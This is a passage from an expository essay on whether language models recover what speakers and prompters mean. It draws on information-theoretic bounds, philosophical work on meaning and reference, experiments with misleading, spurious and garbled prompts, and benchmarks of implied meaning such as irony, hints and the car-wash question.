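A listener without the context has to guess. If $p$ is the chance of guessing right and $|M|$ is the number of possible meanings, then

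$$p \;\le\; 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|M| - 1)}.$$

Here $H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy of $p$, which measures the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The bound comes from Fano's inequality. After the guess, the listener still doesn't know whether it was right or, if it was wrong, which of the other $|M| - 1$ meanings was intended. These two unknowns together have to account for all the uncertainty that the utterance left.

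A language model computes its activations from the utterance, so they can't contain more information about the speaker's meaning than the utterance does. The same limit applies to a perfect model trained on unlimited text.

Because $p$ appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality. With four equally likely readings it is 0.25, the same as picking at random. If the wording rules out two of the four and leaves the others equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the ceiling rises to about 0.81. The best guess would then be right only half the time, so the bound can be quite loose. It depends on how much uncertainty there is but not on how that uncertainty is spread across the readings. One bit could also mean that one reading has a probability of about 0.81 and the other three share the rest equally, in which case the best guess would be right about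 81% of the time.

### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

Experiments can show how close real systems get to the theorem's limit. Cheng and Cotterell began with artificial languages that had ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 symbols. Ten of the symbols had a fixed meaning, while the other five meant something different in each context, so without the context they gave a listener no information about the meaning.

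The six languages differed in how often speakers used the fixed symbols. A small neural network learned to guess the meaning from the symbol alone. Its accuracy rose with the share of fixed symbols but never exceeded the ceiling. When speakers use fixed symbols 40% of the time, the best possible guesser is right 46% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), while the formula gives a ceiling of about 66%. The ceiling also held for languages whose meanings were points in a square.

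For natural language, Cheng and Cotterell used Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out a pronoun if the listener can work it out. Someone who has just had dinner with a friend can ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?", and the friend will know that the missing word is "you". Cheng and Cotterell collected 904,996 short television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either spoken or dropped. Speakers had dropped it in 20.3% of them. They ran a sample of 50,000 subtitles through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and trained probes on the activations to identify the intended pronoun.

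A baseline that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time, and the models did not do much better. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling on accuracy as 93% in a caption and 94% in the text. Most of the correct answers come from sentences that contain the pronoun. In the other sentences, the baseline recovers about a quarter of the dropped pronouns, while the ceiling would allow about two thirds.

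Three of the six models can also process images, but this didn't help, presumably because they were given only the subtitle and not the scene. Cheng and Cotterell calculated the ceiling of 0.94 from 13 possible forms (12 pronouns or none), whereas the models read whole sentences. Other words in a sentence can hint at the missing pronoun, so a better model could exceed the ceiling without contradicting the theorem. The results suggest that isolated subtitles contain few such hints, or that these models didn't use them.

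The colour test used a game in which one player describes one of three colour chips and a partner, who sees the same three, has to pick it. Cheng and Cotterell took 38,975 successful rounds and trained probes to estimate the target colour from a model's activations for the description alone (for example, "Darkish red"). Each of a colour's three coordinates ran from 0 to 1, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target. Every model scored below the ceiling of 0.70.

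This ceiling is less secure than the one for separate meanings. To calculate it, Cheng and Cotterell choose points that are at least two tolerances apart, assign each colour to its nearest point, and apply the first bound to the points. The proof assumes that an estimate within the tolerance of the true colour always has the same nearest point, but this isn't always true. On a line with points at 0.25 and 0.75 and a tolerance of 0.25, a true value of 0.49 and an estimate of 0.51 are only 0.02 apart but have different nearest points. Cheng and Cotterell also had to estimate the remaining uncertainty with a trained classifier, because there are too many possible descriptions to count. So 0.70 is better read as a rough guide than a strict limit.

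### A limit for people too

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on text without its context learn impoverished representations of what speakers intend. But their bound applies to anyone who receives an utterance without its context, including a Mandarin speaker who reads a single subtitle from the middle of a scene, so it doesn't show that a model is any worse than a person at interpreting the same text.

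A prompt can also include its own context. Pasting an email above a request moves part of $C$ into $U$ and can make the request easier to interpret, just as Alan's question does for Barb's "I have to work." The political scientist can do this deliberately by stating which sense of "populist" she means. Cheng and Cotterell accept that context can help in this way but leave measuring how much to later work. They also consider only a single message, so their model doesn't cover a chatbot that asks what the person meant.

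Cheng and Cotterell's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they think state-of-the-art models might get closer to the ceiling. They suggest that the words alone may have been informative enough in cases where smaller or older models did well on tests of implied meaning. Because the experiments rely on probes, they bear on claim (b) but leave claim (c) open.

### Whether a model's own words mean anything

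Philosophers have worked more on the related question of whether the text a model produces means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it doesn't, because models lack the necessary intentions. These intentions needn't be explicit. A child can use words meaningfully without a concept of meaning, as long as the right internal concepts explain what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even these concepts. Software turns "bat" into the same numerical code whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, and the model is trained only to predict more codes. When the output makes sense to us, it is because we pretend a competent speaker wrote it, much as A did with the octopus's praise. They call the result "ersatz meaning".

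A transformer starts from the same numbers for every "bat", but each layer adds information from the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, as the activations did for the identical endings of Kwon's messages. This weakens the point about codes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about identical prompts, for which a model computes the same probabilities whatever the writers meant, but a human reader given only those prompts couldn't tell them apart either. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Ellie Pavlick the view that researchers should settle such questions by studying models' representations, not by thought experiments alone.

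Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, denies that a model's words must be meaningless if the model lacks mental states. On this view, which is close to Stone and Stojnić's, words can get their meaning from an existing language. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make a related argument about reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. Suppose some ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it, whereas the ants have said nothing.

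Luke believes nothing about Peano except this false claim and some trivialities, so his beliefs can't connect the name to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the word's history does, because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is an externalist view, on which reference depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. The words in a model's training text have the same history, so the model's input is more than bare form, even if the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words refer, which they think depends mainly on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers.

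Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a word's history isn't enough for reference without an accompanying intention, borrowing Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some minimal, implicit intention may be necessary, and leave open whether models can have it. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't generally fix its reference in the first place. Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in June 2026, gives an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Internalists look for meaning in the speaker's own concepts, not in a chain of use that leads back to Peano.

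Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that giving a model a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their account, reference depends on whether learning has selected the system's internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour.

An internalist can still think that models' words have meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning comes mainly from the relations between concepts, known as conceptual role. For example, postage stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see or exist only online. Their relations to things like letters and delivery matter more than their appearance, and a model can learn those relations from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the same structure can fit different things. The logical rules for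 "and" also describe a circuit that is on only when both its inputs are on, so following the rules isn't enough to express the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the idea that models only pass on what people have written. A photocopy of a biography has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing, and they argue that even new sentences can inherit meaning from a model's training text in a similar way. They then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from earlier text if nobody had used it for him.

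It would be easy to explain why the name refers to Robespierre if the model had intended it to. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, which means the explanation is accurate, works in many different situations and is easy to use. Lederman and Mahowald argue that people who accept this view have some reason to attribute such states to language models. They doubt that the name could get its reference from the prompt writer's intentions, because it would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the same prompt.

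Most of this dispute is about what the model's own words mean, which shows little about whether it grasps what a prompter means. Luke refers to Peano even though he is wrong about what Peano did, and a model could just as easily refer to populism without registering which sense the political scientist had in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that models learn from many speech communities at once, which may make the reference of their words indeterminate, and "populism" seems a likely example. Conversely, a program that read people's requests and switched on the right lamp could have worked out what they wanted without producing any words.

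The octopus argument concerns the prompter's meaning, and so does Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models can't interpret other people's intentions. Conceptual role is relevant because a model would need to represent the relations between "populism", "elite" and "tax cuts" to distinguish the two senses, though that alone wouldn't be enough to determine which one she meant. According to interpretationism, a chatbot has beliefs about what its users want if attributing those beliefs to it explains its replies well enough. Experiments on its behaviour would then be evidence even about (d).

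## Experiments that change or corrupt the instruction

When a model correctly answers whether one sentence makes another true, the answer alone doesn't show whether the wording of the question mattered. One way to find out is to change the wording. If the model uses what an instruction means, it should do worse when the instruction is irrelevant, misleading or meaningless, but about as well as before when the instruction has typing errors but is still understandable.

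This logic works best when the instruction is the only clue to the task. It rarely is, because the rest of the prompt often shows what the prompter wants, and a good reader would use that too.

### Five kinds of template

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran an early version of the experiment on textual entailment. In this task, a model decides whether one text (the premise) supports the conclusion that another (the hypothesis) is true. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories:

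| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | *premise* Are we justified in saying that "*hypothesis*"? |
| Moderately misleading | *premise* Can that be paraphrased as: "*hypothesis*"? |
| Extremely misleading | *premise* Is this a sports news? *hypothesis* |
| Irrelevant | *premise* If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "*hypothesis*"? |
| Null | *premise* *hypothesis* |

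The models, all long out of date, ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. In most of the tests, the smaller models first trained on 4 to 256 worked examples, while GPT-3 had 16 in its prompt. Every model did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. For GPT-3, only the null templates made a practical difference.

Without examples, only the T0 models, which were instruction-tuned on hundreds of prompts, did much better than chance. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other four kinds. Even so, it scored 78% when the template asked whether the hypothesis was grammatical, as good as its score with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have said "yes" every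 time and scored 52.7%.

Null templates, which add no text to the input, generally did much worse than the rest, so the models weren't simply ignoring the extra text. The answer words mattered even more. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower when "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for its absence. The smaller T0 model often learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a clear question with "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models probably didn't use instructions the way people do.

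Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) found a related result when they altered the examples in a prompt instead of the instruction. Models did about as well when the examples had incorrect labels, which suggested that examples mainly show what the inputs look like and which answers are possible. This counts against the idea that a model learns the task from how inputs are paired with answers. It counts less against the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, since the inputs and the set of possible answers are also evidence about the task. Jerry Wei and colleagues qualified the result in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). When they reversed the labels, small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, but large ones could follow the reversed labels, so at least some large models do use the pairing.

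### What people do with the same instructions

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. They collected 597 responses from online workers and discarded the data of 93 participants who had answered too quickly. The main result used only each person's first item, so practice on earlier items could not affect it.

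The misleading instructions came with sentences for which the stated task and the entailment task had opposite answers. One passage gave "buck" as the word for a male rabbit and "doe" for a female. The instruction asked whether the passage had lots of words in common with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". Someone comparing the words would say yes and someone judging entailment would say no, so the answer showed which task the person was doing.

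People ignored irrelevant instructions much as models did. When a remark about Middle English inflections separated the two sentences, they gave the entailment answer 79% of the time. The four models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored between 67% and 83%. People seem to treat entailment as the default when given two sentences and a yes-or-no choice. Good performance with an irrelevant instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand instructions.

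Most of the models responded to misleading instructions differently from people. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0% on entailment. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on entailment, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models were, though its behaviour varied a lot between instructions. The GPT-4 tested was the June 2023 version, and models have changed a great deal since.

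A small pilot study with students complicates the comparison. Each student answered 32 items with the same instruction. One student, whose instruction asked about grammar, noticed that nearly all the sentences were grammatical and decided that "grammar" might also cover whether a statement was valid given the text. Apparently because the literal question seemed too easy, the student guessed at the researchers' purpose and moved towards judging entailment. A high entailment score after a misleading instruction could therefore come from thinking either too little or a lot about what the prompter meant. In the main experiment, neither people nor models saw a series of items that could reveal such a pattern, so the models' answers there look more like a habit than a guess about the prompter's purpose.

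### Searching for irrelevant prompts that work

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, brought the irrelevant template up to date by searching for the best ones. They used seven benchmarks, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The search has four steps:

1. A generator model writes 24 system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's question. Its own instructions tell it to avoid the subject of the benchmark.
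2. A filter rejects any prompt that contains a forbidden word. For mathematics, the list includes "number", "calculate" and "proof".
3. The target model answers training questions with each remaining prompt. The generator then writes 24 variations on the best five, and the cycle repeats for three rounds.
4. A separate set of questions selects the winner, and a further set provides the final score.

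The comparisons included PromptWizard, which optimises a prompt with full knowledge of the task, and zero-shot chain of thought, a general request to reason step by step. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Target model | Spurious prompt | PromptWizard | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.4 |
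| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 59.8 |

The result for Qwen3.5-27B is striking, but the prompts are less irrelevant than the name suggests. Its winning prompt for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tells the model that it is sorting four coloured tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot, and then asks for the letter of the tile that fits. The prompt contains no science, but it describes a multiple-choice question fairly well. Batorski and colleagues found that the prompts were about as dissimilar to task descriptions as random text was, but their measure compares averaged activations and may well miss a metaphor.

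They also searched for a single prompt that would work on all seven benchmarks. The one for Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3%. It was an ordinary instruction to be brief, telling the model to leave out all explanation and give only the option label or value. Brevity may have helped because the experiments cut off every answer after 256 tokens, and a model that reasons step by step can easily reach that limit before it answers. The paper doesn't test how much of the gap this explains, but it could be a lot.

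Another test replaced most of the text with strings such as "zq!7-aa" and kept only a few words about answering directly with a letter. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these gibberish prompts and 54.4% with the coherent ones, so the story about tiles apparently did not improve the score.

A story could influence the model when the aim was to make it always choose option A. One such prompt describes a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, and never mentions option A. With the best of these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct command to pick the first answer and 56.7% for gibberish. In this case, the model seems to have acted on something the text only implied. Subtler hints failed when the aim was to produce a prime number. Prompts that hinted at one, for example by asking for a result that nobody could split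 into smaller pieces, produced a prime 15% of the time, compared with 66% for a direct command.

The accuracy results don't establish that models ignore what prompters mean, because the question after the spurious prompt still shows the task. A person given a note about tiles and then a chemistry question with four options would most likely answer the chemistry question, as people did in the study by Webson and colleagues. A model that does the same might be recognising what the prompter wants despite the distraction.

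The results of moving prompts between benchmarks are harder to reconcile with that reading. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, with a spurious prompt found for that benchmark, but 14% with prompts found for medical questions. If those prompts asked for an option letter, as the published multiple-choice prompts do, the model probably followed that format, whereas a person would have seen that the question needed a number.

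### Prompts that read as nonsense

Some working prompts have no coherent wording at all. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took ordinary prompts and searched for strings of tokens with nearly the same effect. They sampled 100 answers to the original prompt $p^*$, then changed a candidate prompt $p$ token by token to make those answers as probable as possible. This amounts to reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

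$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\bigl[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is an answer and $P(y \mid p)$ is the probability that the model gives it after prompt $p$. The divergence is zero if the two prompts produce the same distribution of answers.

Melamed and colleagues used the small model Vicuna-7B to search for strings that imitate a given prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", they found a garbled string that ends "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the answers, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The garbled string therefore imitated the original better than a fluent sentence with a similar meaning. Many of the strings also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the top mark to 75 of 100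 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

These strings often contain readable pieces, partly because the most successful searches started from GPT-4's guess. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil" and "két ways" ("két" is Hungarian for "two"). A person asked what it meant might well guess correctly.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied what the individual tokens do. They mainly used Pythia-6.9B, a base model, and searched for ten-token strings that made it produce a particular continuation word for word. One string includes "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they", and the model continues it with "attack the body's own tissues."

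In 73% of the strings, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it usually led into the next word as naturally as in ordinary text. The other tokens that could not be deleted were either keywords or fillers. Keywords had only a few possible substitutes, often with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Fillers could be replaced by many unrelated tokens.

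The four researchers also marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the researchers' judgements were informative. However, they had already seen the continuation, which makes it much easier to spot the relevant words.

Nobody wrote these strings to communicate anything, so a model has no intended meaning to recover. A few keywords and a suitable last word seem to explain much of the effect in Pythia, and the model need not estimate a writer's purpose to use them. This doesn't show that models process ordinary requests only this way, although Rakotonirina and colleagues found that deleting or replacing tokens in natural text had some of the same effects.

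### Recovering a message from damaged text

People also get meaning out of faulty sentences. Someone who hears "the mother gave the candle the daughter" often assumes that the speaker left out "to". Researchers call this noisy-channel inference, because the listener treats the utterance as a message that may have picked up errors on the way. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, set out the standard formula as part of a theory of human conversation:

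$$P(m \mid u) \propto P(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $m$ is a possible message and $u$ is the utterance the listener received. This applies Bayes' rule as Andreas's argument does, with $P(m)$ as the prior, except that $P(u \mid m)$ explicitly allows for errors.

Suppose only one message in a thousand is about giving a daughter to a candle, and the rest are about giving a candle to a daughter. Suppose also that a speaker who means the strange message says this sentence 95% of the time, and a speaker who means the ordinary one drops the "to" and says it 2% of the time. Multiplying how common each message is by how often it produces this sentence gives 0.00095 for the strange message and about 0.02 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary message has a probability of about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a listener can be nearly sure that the speaker didn't mean the sentence literally.

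The formula also predicts that listeners will repair some implausible sentences more often than others. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is just as odd, but to repair it a listener has to assume that the speaker added a "to" by mistake. If people leave words out more often than they add them, listeners should repair this sentence less often than one with a missing "to", and they do. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports the same pattern in ChatGPT, which gave the repaired reading for 92% of the implausible sentences with a missing "to" and for fewer of those with an extra "to". So the ChatGPT of the time was sensitive to how likely each error was, as well as to how plausible the message was. Vicuna did not show the pattern.

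Some models can understand even heavily scrambled text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. The opening "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". When GPT-4 had to restore the sentences, it removed about 95% of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the scrambled version and the original. When it answered questions about scrambled passages, it kept about 88% of the advantage that a readable passage gave it over one made of random letters. Most other models coped when the first and last letters stayed in place but struggled when every letter moved.

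GPT-4's ability to restore scrambled text is impressive because scrambling a word changes the tokens the model receives. But GPT-4 recovered the wording, not necessarily the intended meaning, and its instructions for the restoration task said that the letters were scrambled. Someone can read "Cna yuo mkae tihs shroter?" correctly and still not know whether "this" means the email or its last paragraph.

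Weaker models could also reduce performance when they tried to repair a prompt. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024), one model corrected a faulty instruction before another carried it out. Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected instructions so poorly that performance fell, partly because it added invented content.

Cao and colleagues suggested that models might have learned to handle errors from training text that contained them. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) show that a model can recover from some damage without such training. They trained two small transformers only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers at test time. The larger one still predicted the next number correctly half the time with 40% of the sequence corrupted. Further training on corrupted sequences raised that level to 90%. Number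 sequences are extremely repetitive, though, so their undamaged parts are more helpful than those of most sentences would be.

Garg and Beck also damaged prompts for five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, leaving the answer options and the key parts of each prompt intact. Deleting words or replacing them with words like "the" did the most harm, followed by misspelling words and then adding irrelevant sentences. This fits the noisy-channel account, because a misspelling preserves some information about the original word that deletion removes. But a model might answer correctly without recovering the question, by relying on information learned in training or on the answer options. Performance fell most on questions about a passage, perhaps because answering them depended more on the damaged text.

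Garg and Beck traced the recovery inside the models by replacing activations from a damaged prompt with those from the clean version, one position at a time. The replacement helped most at the damaged words in the early layers, but in later layers it helped more at the undamaged words and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. The information needed to repair the damage therefore seems to spread through the text as the model processes it.

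A probe on the first layer could also predict which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer. Given one prompt that failed and one that succeeded, it ranked the one that failed as riskier about 78% of the time. A chatbot could use such predictions to decide when to ask what the person meant.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Harmless changes of wording affect models a lot, which is odd if models can read scrambled text. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring often causes the problem. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, which presented the same task in different words or formats.

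Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, such as "A" and "B". This can give the wrong score if the model was going to express its answer differently. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Hua and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether each full answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a percentage point.

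That is a strong case against many earlier reports of sensitivity to wording. It does less to explain the results of Webson and Pavlick, who also scored models by comparing the probabilities of answer words. Rigid scoring tends to create differences between prompts, but they found surprisingly few differences in results between good and irrelevant instructions. Hua and colleagues' templates all kept the task the same, so they don't show how models respond to misleading instructions.

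The models also remain somewhat sensitive to harmless rewordings. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions overall, and 48% on GPQA, some templates led to right answers and others to wrong ones. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most probable next token.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that wording has little effect on whether an answer is correct. That seems right for average accuracy, where gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, but 27% is a lot for anyone who depends on individual answers. If the political scientist rewords her question about populism, the average score of her 500 speeches might stay the same while many individual scores change.

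## Tests of implied meaning and unstated goals

People leave out what they expect the reader to fill in, so even a well-worded request can need interpretation. Someone who says "I have to work" may not add "so I'm not going", and someone asking how to get to a car wash may not add that the car has to get there too. Researchers first used indirect language to test whether models fill such gaps. They have since moved on to practical requests, where a literal answer can fail to serve the person's goal.

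### Hints, irony and white lies

If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the reply implies no. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 such exchanges. They wrote each exchange as a sentence with two possible endings, "which means no" and "which means yes", and counted a model as correct if it gave the right version a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

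Models without instruction tuning did little better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 57.7%, and none of the others scored above 61%. GPT-4 scored 81.8%, which rose to 86.5% when its prompt included five examples with reasoning about the reply before the answer.

Only some kinds of instruction tuning helped. Flan-T5, whose developers wrote instructions for whole datasets, scored 60.8%. The largest tuned models from OpenAI, which Ruis and colleagues believe were tuned with a separate instruction for each example, all scored above 70%. This seems to be evidence against OpenAI's suggestion that tuning mostly brings out abilities a base model already has.

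Part of the gap may come from the answer format, though. A tuned model from the company Cohere scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 72.8% with one, and a single example can hardly teach a model what hints mean. Examples with random labels worked just as well, so the examples probably showed the model what kind of answer to give. But format can't explain the whole gap, because with five examples the tuned Cohere model reached 75.4% and the base model it came from reached only 65.1%.

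Some evidence suggests that base models also respond to implied meaning when they don't have to name it. The sentence "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" implies that she detests them because they are rude, whereas "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla" implies no reason. In *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?*, Pan and Kehler added ", and I don't know why" to both kinds of sentence. Two Llama base models, with about 1 and 3 billion weights, gave this ending a lower probability when the sentence implied a reason, but GPT-2 did not. This inference is easier than understanding most hints, but the result shows that training on text alone can make a model's predictions depend on what a sentence implies.

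*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tests seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor, white lies and indirect requests. In one story, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose whether she wants him to take the garbage out (the intended meaning), to tell her his plans (the literal reading), to bring his friends over, or to spend more time with the family. A model's wrong answers show what kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how often it makes them.

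The three largest models scored above chance on nearly every test. Their errors, like people's, were mostly literal readings. They had the most trouble with jokes, irony and remarks that break the normal rules of conversation, such as a change of subject to avoid a question. The best-known of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, chose people's preferred punchline only 55% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and kept only the remark and the question. Both people and models then did much worse on irony, since "it is so pleasant here" could be sincere. Their scores fell less on indirect requests and metaphors. Some indirect requests are so conventional that the words alone are nearly enough to convey the meaning.

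*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test of implied meaning, on which more recent models do well. For example, a speaker tells the model to stack some blue blocks and then "two blocks" next to them, and the model has to infer that these should also be blue. GPT-5.1 correctly inferred what a cooperative speaker meant in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%. These scores aren't comparable with those for "I wore gloves", because the missing detail is always a colour or a number given in the previous instruction.

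### Choosing a reading and replying to it

In ordinary use, a chatbot has to reply to a message without being given a list of possible interpretations. A model that can pick the right interpretation from such a list may not write a reply that fits it. Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, using four of the phenomena from the study by Hu and colleagues.

In one example, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read over the summer, and Kelly answers that she has a list of a million. The tested model writes Annie's reply. GPT-4 had already written two replies for comparison, one as if Kelly had said plainly that she wants to read a lot and one as if she really had a million books on her list. GPT-4 then judged which of the two the model's reply resembled more. Its judgements agreed with those of nine students about 77% of the time.

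Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters replied to the intended meaning only 50 to 55% of the time on average, which is about chance. They did best with indirect requests and worst when a speaker broke the rules of conversation, for example by praising the weather when someone brought up a bad date. Yet in a multiple-choice test, the same models were much better at identifying what such speakers meant.

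When the prompt told Mistral-7B-Instruct what the speaker meant and what kind of non-literal language it was, 75% of the model's replies fitted the intended meaning. When the model had to work out the intention itself before replying, about 60% did. So a model can be told what the prompter means and still give a reply that doesn't fit. Similarly, Kwon's model often gave unrequested feedback to people who wanted recognition, even though its activations encoded that wish.

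The scoring probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. "That's quite an ambitious reading list" is scored as a reply to the literal meaning, but a friend who understood the exaggeration might say it too. Likewise, when someone changes the subject to the weather, the tactful response may be to talk about the weather. These models are also small and old by current standards. The distinction between recognising a meaning and acting on it is more useful than the 50 to 55% figure.

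### The right direction but the wrong size

Many inferences from what people say are a matter of degree. If Jamie tells an insurance agent that a stolen bicycle cost "about $500", the agent may think Jamie is slightly less prepared than someone who says "$500". A friend who is only curious about bicycles would hardly care about the difference.

Stephanie Solt and colleagues measured such impressions in 371 people, who rated speakers from 1 to 7 on traits such as competence and helpfulness. They found ten reliable effects. Five were differences in ratings between precise and approximate speakers, and the other five were cases where such a difference depended on how much precision the situation required.

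Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same task. All three matched the direction of all ten effects. To compare sizes, he divided each model's effect by the human one:

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{model}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{human}}|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the effect in rating points. If people rated the precise speaker half a point higher and a model rated that speaker 1.5 points higher, the ratio would be 3. The ratios differed from the ideal value of 1 by an average of 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini. Gemini often exaggerated effects to two or three times their human size.

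Prompting for several possible explanations of the speaker's wording reduced the average deviation to 0.31 for Claude and 0.85 for Gemini. An example that drew attention to other wordings the speaker could have used raised Gemini's average deviation to 2.09. Apparently, making a model think more about a speaker's choice of words can cause it to overreact to that choice.

These ratings measure what people infer about a speaker rather than what the speaker meant. Jamie, for example, presumably doesn't want to seem unprepared. But both kinds of inference depend on why someone chose certain words. The difference between direction and size matters to anyone who uses a model's answers as numbers, because the political scientist's model could put her speeches in the right order and still exaggerate the differences between them.

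### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. That would be good advice for almost any other errand, but this person needs the car at the car wash.

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which Wunderlich wrote for the AI company Opper, gave each model the question ten times and required it to choose between walking and driving. Five models chose to drive every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% said drive. Presumably few of the others would actually walk to a car wash to wash their car, so a wrong answer to a quick question doesn't prove that someone can't work out what is needed.

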